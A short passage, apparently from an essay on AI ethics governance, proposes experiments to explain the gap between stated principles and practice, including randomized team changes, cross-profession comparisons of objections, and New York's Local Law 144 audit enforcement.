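A company with many product teams could test several of these explanations for the gap between principles and practice by introducing one change at a time in randomly chosen teams. It should count how often a failed test leads to a changed or cancelled product rather than how many forms are completed, because teams can complete forms just to improve the company's image. More than one cause may also be at work. For example, a reviewer with authority to block a launch can make little use of it without understanding the metric.

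To test Do-Ngoc and Carmel's view, researchers could instead give police officers, support workers and engineers the same proposed system and the same power to change it, with no money at stake. If the groups raised different objections, commercial incentives and weak authority could not explain the disagreement. If most of the disagreement disappeared once everyone received a precise definition of harm, vagueness would be the better explanation.

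New York may soon provide evidence about incentives. If the city enforces Local Law 144 more strictly without changing it, a large rise in published audits would suggest that employers already knew how to comply but lacked a reason to. Researchers would need to know how many employers use covered tools to interpret the result. The city could find out by amending the law to require every employer hiring there to declare whether it uses such a tool and, if it claims the law does not apply, explain why.
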